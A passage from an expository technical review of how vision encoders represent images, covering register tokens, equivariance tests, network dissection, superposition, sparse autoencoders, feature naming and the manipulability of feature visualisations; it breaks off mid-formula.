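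Darcet and colleagues gave the network somewhere else to put global information by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. When they trained networks with registers, the unusually long patch tokens disappeared. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly on most tasks, including labelling the contents of an image region by region.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, then showed that the location of a long token is largely arbitrary. In a version of CLIP, fewer than ten units were consistently very active wherever long tokens emerged. When they copied each unit's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the unit to zero everywhere else, the long token appeared at that patch. They could also arrange several long tokens in the shape of a heart.

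Moving the activations to an extra token outside the image left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged, whereas removing them reduced it by about 20%. Accuracy therefore depends on these activations, but hardly on their position in the grid. This differs from a picture, where moving part of the array would change where something appears in the scene.

How common long tokens are depends on the model. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed that long tokens are linked to redundant patches in the largest DINOv2 model. But they also found long tokens in some small models, while Darcet and colleagues had associated them mainly with large ones. Some other tokens received a lot of attention without being unusually long, so length alone doesn't identify every odd token. Registers have become an ordinary design choice. *ViT-5* (2026) includes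 four by default, and *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses them to exchange information between the images in a sequence and keeps them for later tasks.

Suppose the hospital that shares activations with a contractor has a scan with the patient's name printed in one corner. Deleting the tokens for that corner before sending the rest might not remove the name, because other tokens, including registers and those on empty background, may have picked up information from the corner. To be safe, the hospital would have to black out the name on the scan before encoding it.

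### Changing the image to see what changes inside

Another way to study format is to change the image and compare the activations before and after. An encoder f is *equivariant* to a change T if some matching change M of the activations satisfies

f(T(x)) = M(f(x)) for every image x.

If M leaves the activations unchanged, the encoder is invariant to T. Convolutional networks are approximately equivariant to shifts, since an object's values move across the feature maps with the object. Transformers aren't guaranteed to be equivariant to shifts. Moving the photograph by one patch moves the patch contents but not the position embeddings, so the result isn't just the same tokens in new positions.

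The definition is too easy to satisfy if M can be anything. For an encoder with an exact inverse, such as i-RevNet, we can always decode the activations, change the image and encode it again:

M = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹.

This works for any change, even replacing every dog with a teapot. Equivariance is therefore evidence about format only when M is simple, such as when one matrix works for all images and positions.

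### Swapping red and blue

Allakhverdov and colleagues found such a matrix for colour. Their change T swaps the red and blue values of every pixel. They hypothesised that one matrix Q, applied separately to each token t, would turn the activations of the original photograph into those of the swapped one. Swapping twice restores the photograph, so they required QQ = I, where I is the matrix that changes nothing. They also required Q to be orthogonal (QᵀQ = I), which means it preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them.

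To fit Q, they ran 1,024 COCO photographs and their colour-swapped versions through the encoder. This gave pairs of tokens, t and t*, from the same position in the two versions. They then looked for the orthogonal matrix that minimises

Σ ‖Qt − t*‖²

over all the pairs. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. Add up the products t*tᵀ to get one matrix C, factor it by singular value decomposition as C = UDVᵀ, and set Q = UVᵀ. Afterwards, they adjusted Q so that applying it twice changes nothing.

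To test Q, they encoded new photographs, multiplied every token by Q, and passed the result to their decoder. For SigLIP2, the rebuilt images had red and blue swapped and looked nearly identical to reconstructions of photographs whose colours they had swapped directly in the pixels. The decoder's prior is unlikely to explain this, because the decoder learned from ordinary photographs, which don't contain orange skies. The evidence consists of example images, though. A stronger test would compare the distance from Qt to t* with the distance from t to t* on new photographs.

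Q leaves some directions in a token's 768-dimensional space unchanged and reverses others. The reversed directions carry something like the difference between red and blue. Swapping red and blue in a single pixel with values (r, g, b) has the same structure, since it leaves g and r + b unchanged and reverses the sign of r − b. As a matrix, the swap has eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix scales the directions it doesn't turn) of 1, 1 and −1.

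The two requirements on Q force its eigenvalues to be 1 or −1, so finding those values in Q is not evidence for the hypothesis. Allakhverdov and colleagues found better evidence when they fitted a matrix by ordinary regression, without either requirement. Its eigenvalues also clustered near 1 and −1.

Part of this result comes from the transformer's first step, which multiplies each patch by a matrix E. Swapping colours within the patch is also multiplication by a matrix, P, so if E has an inverse, EPE⁻¹ performs the swap exactly on the first layer's tokens once we subtract the position embeddings. We couldn't have predicted that a single matrix would still work well at the last layer, after many non-linear steps. Fitting the same kind of matrix to an untrained encoder would show how much of this depends on training.

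The last layer thus seems to have a mixed format. Q changes each token without moving anything between tokens, so a token's position in the grid still shows where a colour is, while a direction within the token shows which colour it is. In this respect the tokens resemble the pixels of a photograph, which also have a position in a grid and numbers for their colour, though tokens are larger and have 768 values instead of three.

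But the activations are laid out like the image only down to the level of whole patches. A token for 16 by 16 pixels has no smaller grid inside it, so any finer position, such as whether an edge runs through the left or right half of the patch, must also be a pattern across the 768 numbers. Allakhverdov and colleagues only considered matrices that act on one token at a time, so their experiment doesn't rule out that some of a patch's colour information is stored in the tokens of other patches.

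In another experiment, Allakhverdov and colleagues reduced the blue values to 90% and fitted a matrix to imitate the change. Applying the matrix repeatedly removed progressively more blue, as expected. Twelve applications correspond to 0.9¹², or about 28% of the original blue.

In the other experiment, they fitted a matrix that turns the activations of grey photographs into those of colour photographs. It worked well for grass, sky and skin, whose colours are easy to predict, but a grey photograph of a car doesn't determine whether the car is red or blue. The matrix must supply a typical colour for whatever the token represents. The experiment shows that the encoder links objects to their usual colours in a simple way, but it doesn't show whether the true colour survives in the activations.

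### Does every channel contain the whole scene?

In the preprint *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) argues that convolutional classifiers have a very different layout, in which each deep channel holds a version of the whole scene and much of this shared content cancels out when the classifier combines the channels.

The method makes a picture for each channel as follows.

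1. Run the photograph through the encoder and add up the squares of one channel's activations.
2. Use backpropagation to compute how each pixel affects half that sum. This produces an array shaped like the image.
3. At several points on the way back to the pixels, centre and rescale the signal, using a learned scale and offset.

Shu trains these scales and offsets so that a weighted sum of the channel pictures matches the photograph, while the encoder stays fixed. The resulting pictures all show the whole scene but differ in colour, texture and emphasis.

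For the second claim, Shu multiplies each channel's picture by the classifier's weight for the predicted category and adds up the results. In a test on bird photographs, 42.5% of the energy (the sum of squared pixel values) was on the bird, both in channels with positive weights and in those with negative weights. In the full sum, 72.2% was on the bird. Subtracting the negatively weighted channels can raise this share by cancelling out the background. For example, if one channel has a value of 5 on the background and 7 on the bird, and another has 5 and 4, subtracting the second from the first leaves 0 on the background and 3 on the bird.

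There is a serious problem with reading the pictures as the content of single channels, because backpropagation also uses the state of every earlier layer. Suppose a network computes hidden activations h = max(0, Wx) from an image x, and a channel consists of the single number c = v·h. Step 2 then gives

c WᵀDv,

where D is a table of ones and zeros that records which hidden units are active for this image. With thousands of hidden units, D can contain a great deal of information about the photograph, even though c is only one number. The picture can therefore show a scene that the channel doesn't hold. The data-processing inequality offers no protection here, since information reaches the picture without passing through the channel.

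For the same reason, Shu's comparison with older methods is uneven. On ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet, the new method reached an SSIM of 0.417, against 0.159 for a trained decoder like that of Dosovitskiy and Brox. The decoder received only the deepest activations, while the new method also used those from all the layers below.

The training procedure may also contribute to the effect. Each training step samples eight channels and rewards their combined picture for matching the full photograph. This favours scales and offsets that make each channel's picture resemble the whole scene.

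Shu's untrained baseline leaves only the scales and offsets untrained, while the encoder is still a trained classifier. On the bird photographs, SSIM fell from 0.378 to 0.014 with this baseline, so the method needs learned scales and offsets to produce a likeness. We would need the same pictures from an encoder with random weights to find out whether learning to classify creates the whole-scene channels. Such encoders can be easy to invert, as He and colleagues found, so they might produce similar pictures.

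The measurements are also better evidence of what the channels share than of how they differ. A single pattern accounted for 77.4% of the energy in the channel pictures of the bird photographs, compared with 15.2% in the strongest of several scrambled controls. But after Shu subtracted the average picture from every channel, the leading pattern accounted for only 13.4%, slightly less than in the corresponding control. We would expect the earlier layers to add the shared scene to every picture.

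One result depends less on whether the pictures are faithful. Shu marked the tail in a photograph of a Birman cat and ranked the channels by how much of their energy fell on it. After removing the top 70% of channels, the average probability of "Birman" on other photographs of the breed was 0.61, compared with 0.88 after removing the bottom 70% and 0.83 after removing the same number at random. The pictures evidently contain some information about which channels matter for this breed, even if they exaggerate what each channel holds.

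The method worked much less well on a vision transformer. Across 185 pet photographs, the pictures had an average correlation of 0.217 with the originals, compared with 0.009 when the corrections were untrained and −0.038 for plain backpropagation. Training the corrections helped, but a correlation of 0.217 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in the pixels. The pictures had only about 8% of the original contrast, and Shu had to enhance them to make the outlines easy to see. Adding up the positive and negative parts also did not concentrate the energy on the animal, so the evidence for cancellation comes only from convolutional networks.

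## Can activations be split into features that people can name?

Supporters of labelled features start with the several hundred numbers inside a single token, which have no layout of their own. They hold that a network learns to detect properties that help with its task, such as wheels, fur or lettering, and that each property has its own direction in activation space. The activations for an image are then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present. Supporters accept that single units often seem to respond to a mix of properties, but say this is because the directions don't line up with the units. They think a suitable method can recover the directions and separate the sum into them.

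### When does a unit count as a wheel detector?

Early work tried to name individual units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether a unit in a convolutional network is active in the same image regions that people have labelled with a particular concept. They assembled images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, and compared each unit with 1,197 concepts.

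1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the positions above the threshold. Call this active region M.
4. Compare M with the region L that people labelled with the concept:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.

The sums include only images that have labels of the relevant kind. This score, called intersection over union, is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues count the unit as a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and they label it with the concept that gave that score.

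Suppose the images have a million positions, so the unit is active at 5,000 of them. People have labelled 20,000 positions as "wheel", and 3,000 of those fall inside the active region. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 = 22,000 positions. The score is 3,000 / 22,000, or about 0.14, which is high enough that the unit counts as a wheel detector.

In this example, even a unit that is active only on wheels would score just 0.25, because its active region is so much smaller than the wheels, so a cut-off of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks. To pass, the unit needs about 960 of its 5,000 active positions on wheels, compared with 100 expected by chance. A unit can therefore count as a "wheel detector" even if four fifths of its strongest activations are somewhere else.

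Bau and colleagues asked people to judge labels for units in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places, considering only units in which people had already found a meaning. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of these units in the last convolutional layer, but only 37% in the first. For labels written by people, the figures were 91% and 82%.

Another of their experiments compared individual units with random combinations of them. They multiplied the 256 values at each position in the last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix. This loses no information, because a next layer that first undid the rotation would give the same answers as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so individual units match nameable concepts more often than random combinations do. The likely reason is that a convolutional network sets negative values to zero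 separately for each unit, so training tends to line features up with units.

Feature visualisation searches for a picture in the same way as feature inversion, except that it raises a unit's activation instead of matching a target. The resulting picture shows what activates the unit strongly. Activation atlases, which OpenAI developed with researchers at Google, extended this from single units to the patterns that units form together. The researchers collected hundreds of thousands of these patterns and made pictures of them.

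One atlas compared woks with frying pans. It showed the expected differences in shape, but also suggested that the network associated noodles with woks. When researchers added noodles to a corner of the image, the network misclassified it 45% of the time. The atlas had therefore helped people find a real property of the network, even though no single unit had to stand for "noodles".

### Three features in two units

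Many units are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to both mobile phones and rulers. A common explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving the features directions that overlap slightly.

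Two units have room for only two perpendicular directions, but a third fits if we allow some overlap. Let the features be "wheel", "red" and "lettering", and place their directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Multiplying the activations by a feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the reading for that feature. If the image contains only a wheel, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the image contains a wheel and something red, the activations are d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87). The readings are now 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the two correct features appear at half strength. If all three features are present, their directions cancel out and the activations are (0, 0), the same as for an image with none of them.

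Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. It also produces polysemantic units. The first unit here is positive for wheels and negative for both red things and lettering.

Larger layers have far more room. With 768 units, two random directions have a cosine of typically 1/√768, or about 0.036, so tens of thousands of directions can share the space with little overlap between any two. But the small overlaps add up. If n features are active at strength 1, reading one more feature picks up interference of about √(n/768). That comes to 0.2 for 30 active features and 0.8 for 500, at which point the interference is nearly as large as the feature itself. (A trained network could arrange its directions better than chance does.)

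### Taking the sum apart

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to search for such directions without specifying the properties in advance. They record a layer's activations for many images, then train the autoencoder to rebuild each image's activations from a few entries in a learned dictionary.

1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b, computes a weighted sum for each dictionary entry, and sets negative results to zero: a = max(0, W(z − b)). Each number in a is the activation of one feature. There are usually more features than the layer has units.
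2. A sparsity rule keeps most of these numbers at or near zero. One version adds a penalty to the loss, and another, called TopK, keeps only the K largest.
3. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction and adds everything up: ẑ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b. The directions d₁, d₂ and so on form the dictionary.
4. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to reduce

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …).

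The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, and λ sets how heavily the second term penalizes using features. With TopK, the second term is unnecessary.

Suppose an autoencoder has found the three directions in the example and uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, with b = 0. For an image that contains only a wheel, at strength 2, z is (2, 0), the features are 2, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. For the red wheel, z is (0.5, 0.87) and the features are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), which points in the same direction as z but is half as long.

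If we add a fourth dictionary entry that points along (0.5, 0.87), it can rebuild the red wheel exactly with an activation of 1, for a penalty of λ. "Wheel" and "red" would need activations of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. If red wheels are common enough, training will favour a single "red wheel" feature over the two simpler ones. A larger dictionary can therefore contain different features as well as more of them, so the list we get depends on both the network and the autoencoder's settings.

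The penalty also makes the features too weak. For the wheel at strength 2, the best activation is 2 − λ/2, because lowering the activation slightly reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. TopK avoids this. Matryoshka autoencoders change the reconstruction term rather than the penalty. The first few dictionary entries must rebuild the activations as well as they can on their own, as must a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary.

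### Missing curves and mixed units

Some of the best early evidence for features in superposition came from InceptionV1, a convolutional network. Researchers had found units that respond to curves at different orientations, but some orientations were missing. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found curve detectors for missing orientations. This is more persuasive than a list of features picked out afterwards, because researchers could already tell from the known units what was missing.

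Pach and colleagues measured whether features in CLIP are *monosemantic*, meaning that each responds to one concept. They trained autoencoders on the token that summarises the whole image, using ImageNet photographs, and scored each feature by how similar the photographs that activate it are:

MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ.

The sums run over all pairs of different photographs n and m. The weight ã is the feature's activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and s is the cosine between the vectors that another encoder, DINOv2, produces for the two photographs. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. A feature that is inactive on most photographs would then score close to zero, so the published scores near 1 presumably come from the weighted average.)

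In all five layers tested, the best of CLIP's own units scored 0.01. The best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the dictionary had no more entries than the layer had units, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many entries as units. In the last layer, about 90% of the features from the smallest dictionary scored higher than the original units.

To test whether the score matches human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed participants the 16 photographs that most activated each of two features and asked which set looked more alike. The majority answer agreed with the score on 79% of 1,000 such questions. Agreement was 56% when the two features' scores were less than 0.1 apart and 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

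The contrast with CLIP's own units comes partly from how the score is calculated. An autoencoder feature is exactly zero for most photographs, so those photographs don't affect its score. A CLIP unit has a positive or negative value for every photograph, and rescaling puts typical values in the middle of the range. Every photograph then counts, so the score is close to the similarity of random pairs, even if the photographs that activate the unit most strongly all show parrots. A feature active on only two nearly identical photographs, by contrast, would score close to 1.

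The choice of encoder also matters, because every feature looks more consistent when CLIP supplies the vectors. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that CLIP's vectors for two photographs have an average cosine of 0.52, compared with 0.07 for DINOv3. Their alternative needs no second encoder. For two photographs, it divides the number of features that both activate by the number that at least one of them activates. If one photograph activates "wheel", "red" and "metal" and another activates "wheel", "metal" and "road", the result is 2/4. A feature's score is the average of these results over pairs of photographs that activate it.

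Both scores probably favour features for kinds of object. A feature that responded only to red would be active for red cars, apples and dresses. These have little else in common, so the feature would score badly despite having a one-word name.

These scores also leave out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Pach and colleagues' autoencoder explained 31.3% of the variation in CLIP's activations with one active feature per image, 66.8% with 20, and 74.9% with 50. Stricter sparsity made the features more consistent but the reconstruction worse. A list of 20 named features presented as the layer's content would therefore omit about a third of the variation.

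### How many features does one patch need?

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 49,152 features each on every layer of a CLIP encoder that represents each token with 768 numbers. Each patch token activated 300 to 700 features, and patches near the centre of the image activated the most. Similar autoencoders for the language model GPT-2 activated 20 to 50 features per token.

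The number of features used to describe a patch depends heavily on the sparsity rule. By the estimate above, interference among 500 features would be severe, which seems to count against describing a patch as a short list. But in *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) allowed an average of 30 features per token in a similar CLIP encoder, and their autoencoder still explained about 90% of the variation. I suspect most of the several hundred features in the other experiment add only small corrections.

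Joseph and colleagues also steered individual features. They set a feature's activation to a high value in every patch, ran the rest of the encoder, and measured how strongly CLIP then matched the image with each of 5,000 words. Of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 clearly shifted the match towards particular words, and about 100 shifted it entirely to one concept. For example, one feature made CLIP match any image with "dragon".

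Steering a sample of a quarter of the features (about 12,000) reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering a quarter of the original units (192) reached about 50. Each unit therefore reached more words on average than each feature. The autoencoder gives researchers a much larger set of controls, but an individual feature isn't necessarily a better control than an individual unit.

### Is a rotation enough?

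Units can also be mixed without superposition. In the earlier example, the units r + d and r − d were mixed, and a change of axes was enough to separate their features. Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conceptualizing Embeddings* that much of the apparent mixing in image-text models is of this kind.

The CEDAR method applies a rotation U to the activations, keeps the k values largest in magnitude, sets the rest to zero and rotates the result back. Training chooses the U that loses the least information. The rotation keeps the number of axes the same and can be undone exactly, so information is lost only when the smaller values are discarded. In user studies, participants preferred the concepts that CEDAR assigned to images over those from a Matryoshka autoencoder.

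Bau and colleagues' random rotation destroyed most of the nameable units in AlexNet, and CEDAR suggests that a well-chosen rotation can create them in a model whose units are mixed. Similarly, Pach and colleagues found that autoencoders with no more features than the layer has units still produced features far more consistent than those units. Much of the benefit of these methods seems to come from requiring sparsity, even without extra dimensions.

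But a rotation of 768 units gives only 768 perpendicular axes, so if the network represents tens of thousands of features, most must still share axes. People in a user study mainly judge the strongest concepts in ordinary photographs, which may be the ones a rotation separates best. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out superposition for rarer features.

### A model that is sparse from the start

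Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, built sparsity into the model instead of splitting up the activations of an already trained one. They widened CLIP's output from 768 numbers to 55,296, set negative values to zero, and then trained the model from scratch on 2.2 billion image-text pairs with the usual contrastive objective. For a typical input, 0.66% and 0.47% of the output values are above zero in the two resulting models, which is a few hundred features in each.

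| Model | Active values | ImageNet accuracy | Average of six classification tests | Right image found for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100% | 78.0% | 75.1% | 45.5% |
| Sparse | 0.66% | 77.1% | 75.6% | 43.7% |
| Sparser | 0.47% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 41.8% |

Classification hardly suffered, but the sparse models were worse at matching images with captions. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because the models mostly represent the main subject of an image, while captions often mention several things. The wider output also gives the image encoder 14% more weights, so we can't tell how well an equally sparse model of the original size would perform.

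They report that their features are more consistent than those of two existing CLIP autoencoders, but the advantage is modest. Photographs that activate the same feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.559 in the sparser model and about 0.52 in the autoencoders. The average for the whole dataset was already 0.485, because the CLIP encoder used to compute all these values gives even unrelated photographs fairly similar vectors.

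Unlike an autoencoder's features, this model's features are the output itself, so they leave none of it out. This makes the model the closest of these systems to a list of labelled entries. It shows that a network can work well with this format, but not that ordinary networks use it. Because the output is a pooled vector, the list contains no grid of positions.

### Who supplies the names?

An autoencoder produces numbered features, and a person or a language model that accepts images then has to name them. The most common method is to collect the images that activate a feature most and look for what they have in common. Kubaty and colleagues' feature 347, for instance, responds most to photographs of caught fish and people with fishing equipment.

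Models like CLIP allow a more direct method, because they place images and text in the same space. If d is a feature's direction and t is the text encoder's vector for a word, Kubaty and colleagues choose the word that maximises

d·t / (‖d‖‖t‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between them. Their axis 347 gets the label "lure". This method returns a word for every feature, including those that no word in the vocabulary fits.

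Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through their model's text encoder and recorded which ones activated each feature most. For most features, these words matched the images that activated the feature. One feature responded to photographs of British currency, buildings and food, and its top words were mostly names of British cities. The content of a feature could change completely during training. One feature responded most to "goatee" at first, later to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to David Beckham.

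Descriptions based on the images that activate a feature most can pick up the wrong part of the scene. If a feature responds to branches, and the photographs with the most branches also show birds, a language model may describe it as a bird feature. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* by removing the photographs. They use Gemma 3 and InternVL3, which are language models with vision encoders.

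1. Give the model a blank white image.
2. At a chosen layer of the vision encoder, add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every position.
3. Let the rest of the model run as usual, and ask it to describe what it sees.

The description then reflects what the feature does to the model's output rather than which photographs activate it. Pach and colleagues had found a similar effect with LLaVA, another such model. They gave it a white image, asked for a short love poem and increased the activation of a feature for pencils. As they increased it further, the poem's subject changed from love to pencils.

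To compare methods, Ferrando and colleagues generated an image from each description and measured how often it activated the feature more than a random photograph did. Guessing would give 50%. For Gemma 3, steering alone with a blank image reached 67.5%, and descriptions of the top images reached 79.1% when the images showed where the feature was active. Steering the feature while the model was given its top images worked best, at 83.8%. A blank image therefore removes useful evidence as well as misleading context. These scores don't establish whether any of the labels is accurate enough to rely on.

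### A separate map for each feature

Researchers can also apply autoencoders to patch tokens. Each feature then has an activation at every position in the grid, and these activations form a map. Once people have named the features, the maps show which named features are active and where. Patch tokens can therefore combine labels with a picture-like layout, as the channels of a convolutional network can.

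The map is useful only if the feature responds to what is in each patch, but as we have seen, a patch token may hold information about the whole scene. To test this, Ro and colleagues took the five images that activated each feature most and made two crops of each image, one shifted from the other by one patch both across and down. Most patches appear in both crops with the same pixels, but at different positions and with slightly different surroundings.

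They then compared the feature's two maps over the shared patches using the *earth mover's distance*, which is the average distance that the activation in one map would have to travel to turn it into the other. If a feature is active on a single patch in the first crop and on a patch three columns away from it in the second, the distance is 3. Dividing this distance by the diagonal of the shared grid gives the feature's contextual dependency score.

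Most features scored low, meaning their activation stayed with the same content. A smaller group scored much higher. For the CLIP encoder with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, Ro and colleagues set the boundary between the two groups at 0.14, where the activation moves by about 2.6 patches on average. The high-scoring features were active mainly in the unusually long tokens that Darcet and colleagues had found in plain background. Their average activation was 83 in long tokens and less than 2 in others.

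To see what each group contributes, Ro and colleagues subtracted its part of the reconstruction from the patch tokens. They then trained linear probes on the rest, one to predict the image's category and another to label the scene region by region.

| CLIP encoder | Tokens given to the probe | Category accuracy | Region score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | all features (17,329 local, 7,247 context-dependent) | 74.8% | 25.9 |
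| B/16 | local features removed | 64.9% | 11.7 |
| B/16 | context-dependent features removed | 75.5% | 26.0 |
| L/14-336px | all features (22,323 local, 10,445 context-dependent) | 80.7% | 24.9 |
| L/14-336px | local features removed | 82.9% | 15.5 |
| L/14-336px | context-dependent features removed | 82.1% | 24.0 |

In both encoders, removing the local features sharply lowered the region score, while removing the others hardly changed it. Ro and colleagues found the same pattern in DINOv2, SigLIP2 and DeiT3, a transformer trained for classification. The local group is more than twice as large, so removing it would probably do more damage anyway, but size can't explain why removing it halfway through the larger encoder ruined the region labels but improved the category accuracy. The local features seem to hold most of the information about where things are, while the category is available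 from either group.

Some of the category information may not be in any feature. Subtracting one group of features leaves the other group plus whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, which is about 12% of the variation in the larger encoder. A probe can use the part it failed to rebuild even though that part is unnamed.

Shifting the crop is also a practical way to check a map. Someone inspecting the map for a "pedestrian" feature in a driving system could shift the frame by one patch and see whether the bright spot stays on the pedestrian. If it moves to an empty stretch of road, the feature may still carry information about pedestrians, but the bright spot's position doesn't show where they are.

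## Do the names say what the features respond to and do?

Shifting the crop can show whether a "pedestrian" feature stays on the pedestrian, but not whether "pedestrian" is the right name for it. A name based on the few images that activate a feature most strongly may not fit the many that activate it less, and it does not show what later layers do with the feature.

### A centipede, a truck and a bridge

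Neuroscientists also name cells in the brain's visual areas after the pictures that make them fire. In John's *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons "Want"* (2026), the neuroscientist Binxu Wang warns that a name such as "cat neuron" can be useful but "can also be a trap". Researchers choose the test pictures, so they may never show the cell the pattern that would make it fire most.

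Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used neural firing to choose the pictures instead. They recorded from electrodes in the visual areas of macaques while a search algorithm steered an image generator towards the pictures that produced the most firing. At each recording site they ran two searches side by side, one with DeePSim, which generates textures without coherent objects, and the other with BigGAN, which generates realistic objects.

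At one site, the DeePSim search produced a picture of a brown curved surface, and the BigGAN search produced one of a bird-like creature on grass. The two pictures drove about the same firing rate. They shared a curved edge, which in the second picture was part of the bird's neck. Someone who had run only the BigGAN search might have called this site a bird detector.

Another cell responded strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. This mixture could reflect superposition, but Wang and Ponce think such cells more likely respond to a small shape that occurs in all the pictures. To test this idea, they mapped which parts of the generated images best accounted for the firing. The maps from two searches at the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for different sites. The difference is real but small, so it doesn't rule out superposition. But it suggests that a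 cell that responds to seemingly unrelated pictures may still respond to something people can name, though smaller than the things they first try to name.

When the same paired searches were run on units in convolutional networks, textures produced higher activations than objects in every layer, even the last, where each unit stands for a category of object. A "cup" unit may therefore respond more to a texture with no recognisable cup than to the best cup BigGAN can generate. DeePSim, which produced the textures, can generate a wider range of images, which may explain part of its advantage. Still, the result shows that a unit's name can fail to describe what activates it most, even when the unit was trained to represent the named category.

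### Predicting the response to a new image

A label is more convincing if it predicts how the feature responds to images that weren't used to choose the label. To test this, a researcher gives a person or a model the label and a set of new images, asks which images will activate the feature, and compares the answers with the real activations.

Suppose the 20 images that activate a feature most all show wheels. Among 10,000 new images, 300 show wheels, the feature is active on 500, and 150 meet both conditions. The label "wheel" is right for half of the images it picks out, but it accounts for only 30% of the images that activate the feature. The F1 score combines the two:

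F1 = 2 × 150 / (300 + 500) = 0.375.

The score depends on which images the researcher tests. If half of them come from the feature's strongest activations and the other half don't activate it at all, the name "wheel" could get a nearly perfect score. The test images should therefore cover weak and moderate activations too.

Weak activations may matter less, though, because a feature's contribution to the layer is its direction multiplied by its activation. If the feature's activation averages 4 on the 150 wheel images and 1 on the other 350, wheel images account for 600 of the total activation of 950, or 63%. "Wheel" would then be a fair name for most of what the feature contributes, but it would still be a poor guide to when the feature is active.

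### Hiding the Mona Lisa in a classifier

Feature visualisation avoids having to choose test images by searching for the image that activates a unit most. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make the resulting images depict almost anything.

They started with InceptionV1 and took two of its units: F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to doughnuts. They also trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the visualisation search. This is easy because the search starts from noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph. They then added three units, which in effect compute

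B = max(0, D − kE), C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)) and A = B + C,

where k is a large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During the search, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. With a small change to the circuit, the visualisation showed the Mona Lisa. Replacing the visualisations of the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

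Geirhos and colleagues' other method needs no classifier. It relies on visualisations activating units far more strongly than photographs do. They added components to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero until activations exceed anything a photograph produces. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

An inspector therefore can't rely on visualisations if the developer has a reason to mislead. But these experiments don't show that visualisations mislead in a network nobody has tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They made a visualisation for each category and compared the activations it produced in earlier layers with those produced by photographs. On their scale, two photographs of the same category score 1 and two from different categories score 0. Through roughly the first two thirds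 of the layers, visualisations scored close to 0, so the one for "cat" was about as similar to cat photographs as a photograph from another category was. Scores rose in the later layers.

The test covers only the last-layer units of one network, visualised with one method. Some of the mismatch in early layers is harmless, since a visualisation may have odd colours and still show the right object. But the mismatch extends to layers that other researchers have described as responding to parts of objects, where a good visualisation of a cat should resemble a cat.

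Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing a unit's lowest and highest activations and the images that produce them never guarantees a better prediction for other images than the midpoint between the two activations. For example, two units might both have their lowest activation, 0, for a blank image and their highest, 1, for a perfect wheel. Their visualisations would be identical, even if one unit had an activation of 0.9 for most photographs and the other 0.1. A guarantee requires strong assumptions, such as that the unit's activation is a straight-line function of a single input.

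This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often visualisations mislead in practice. They can still be a good source of hypotheses, as the activation atlas of woks and frying pans was. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore rather than confirm.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

A label can also be accurate for a feature that another training run would not have produced. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained sparse autoencoders four times on the same activations and changed only the random seed. To compare two dictionaries, they paired the entries one to one in the way that gives the highest average cosine:

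stability = (1/n) Σ dᵢ·d′ᵢ,

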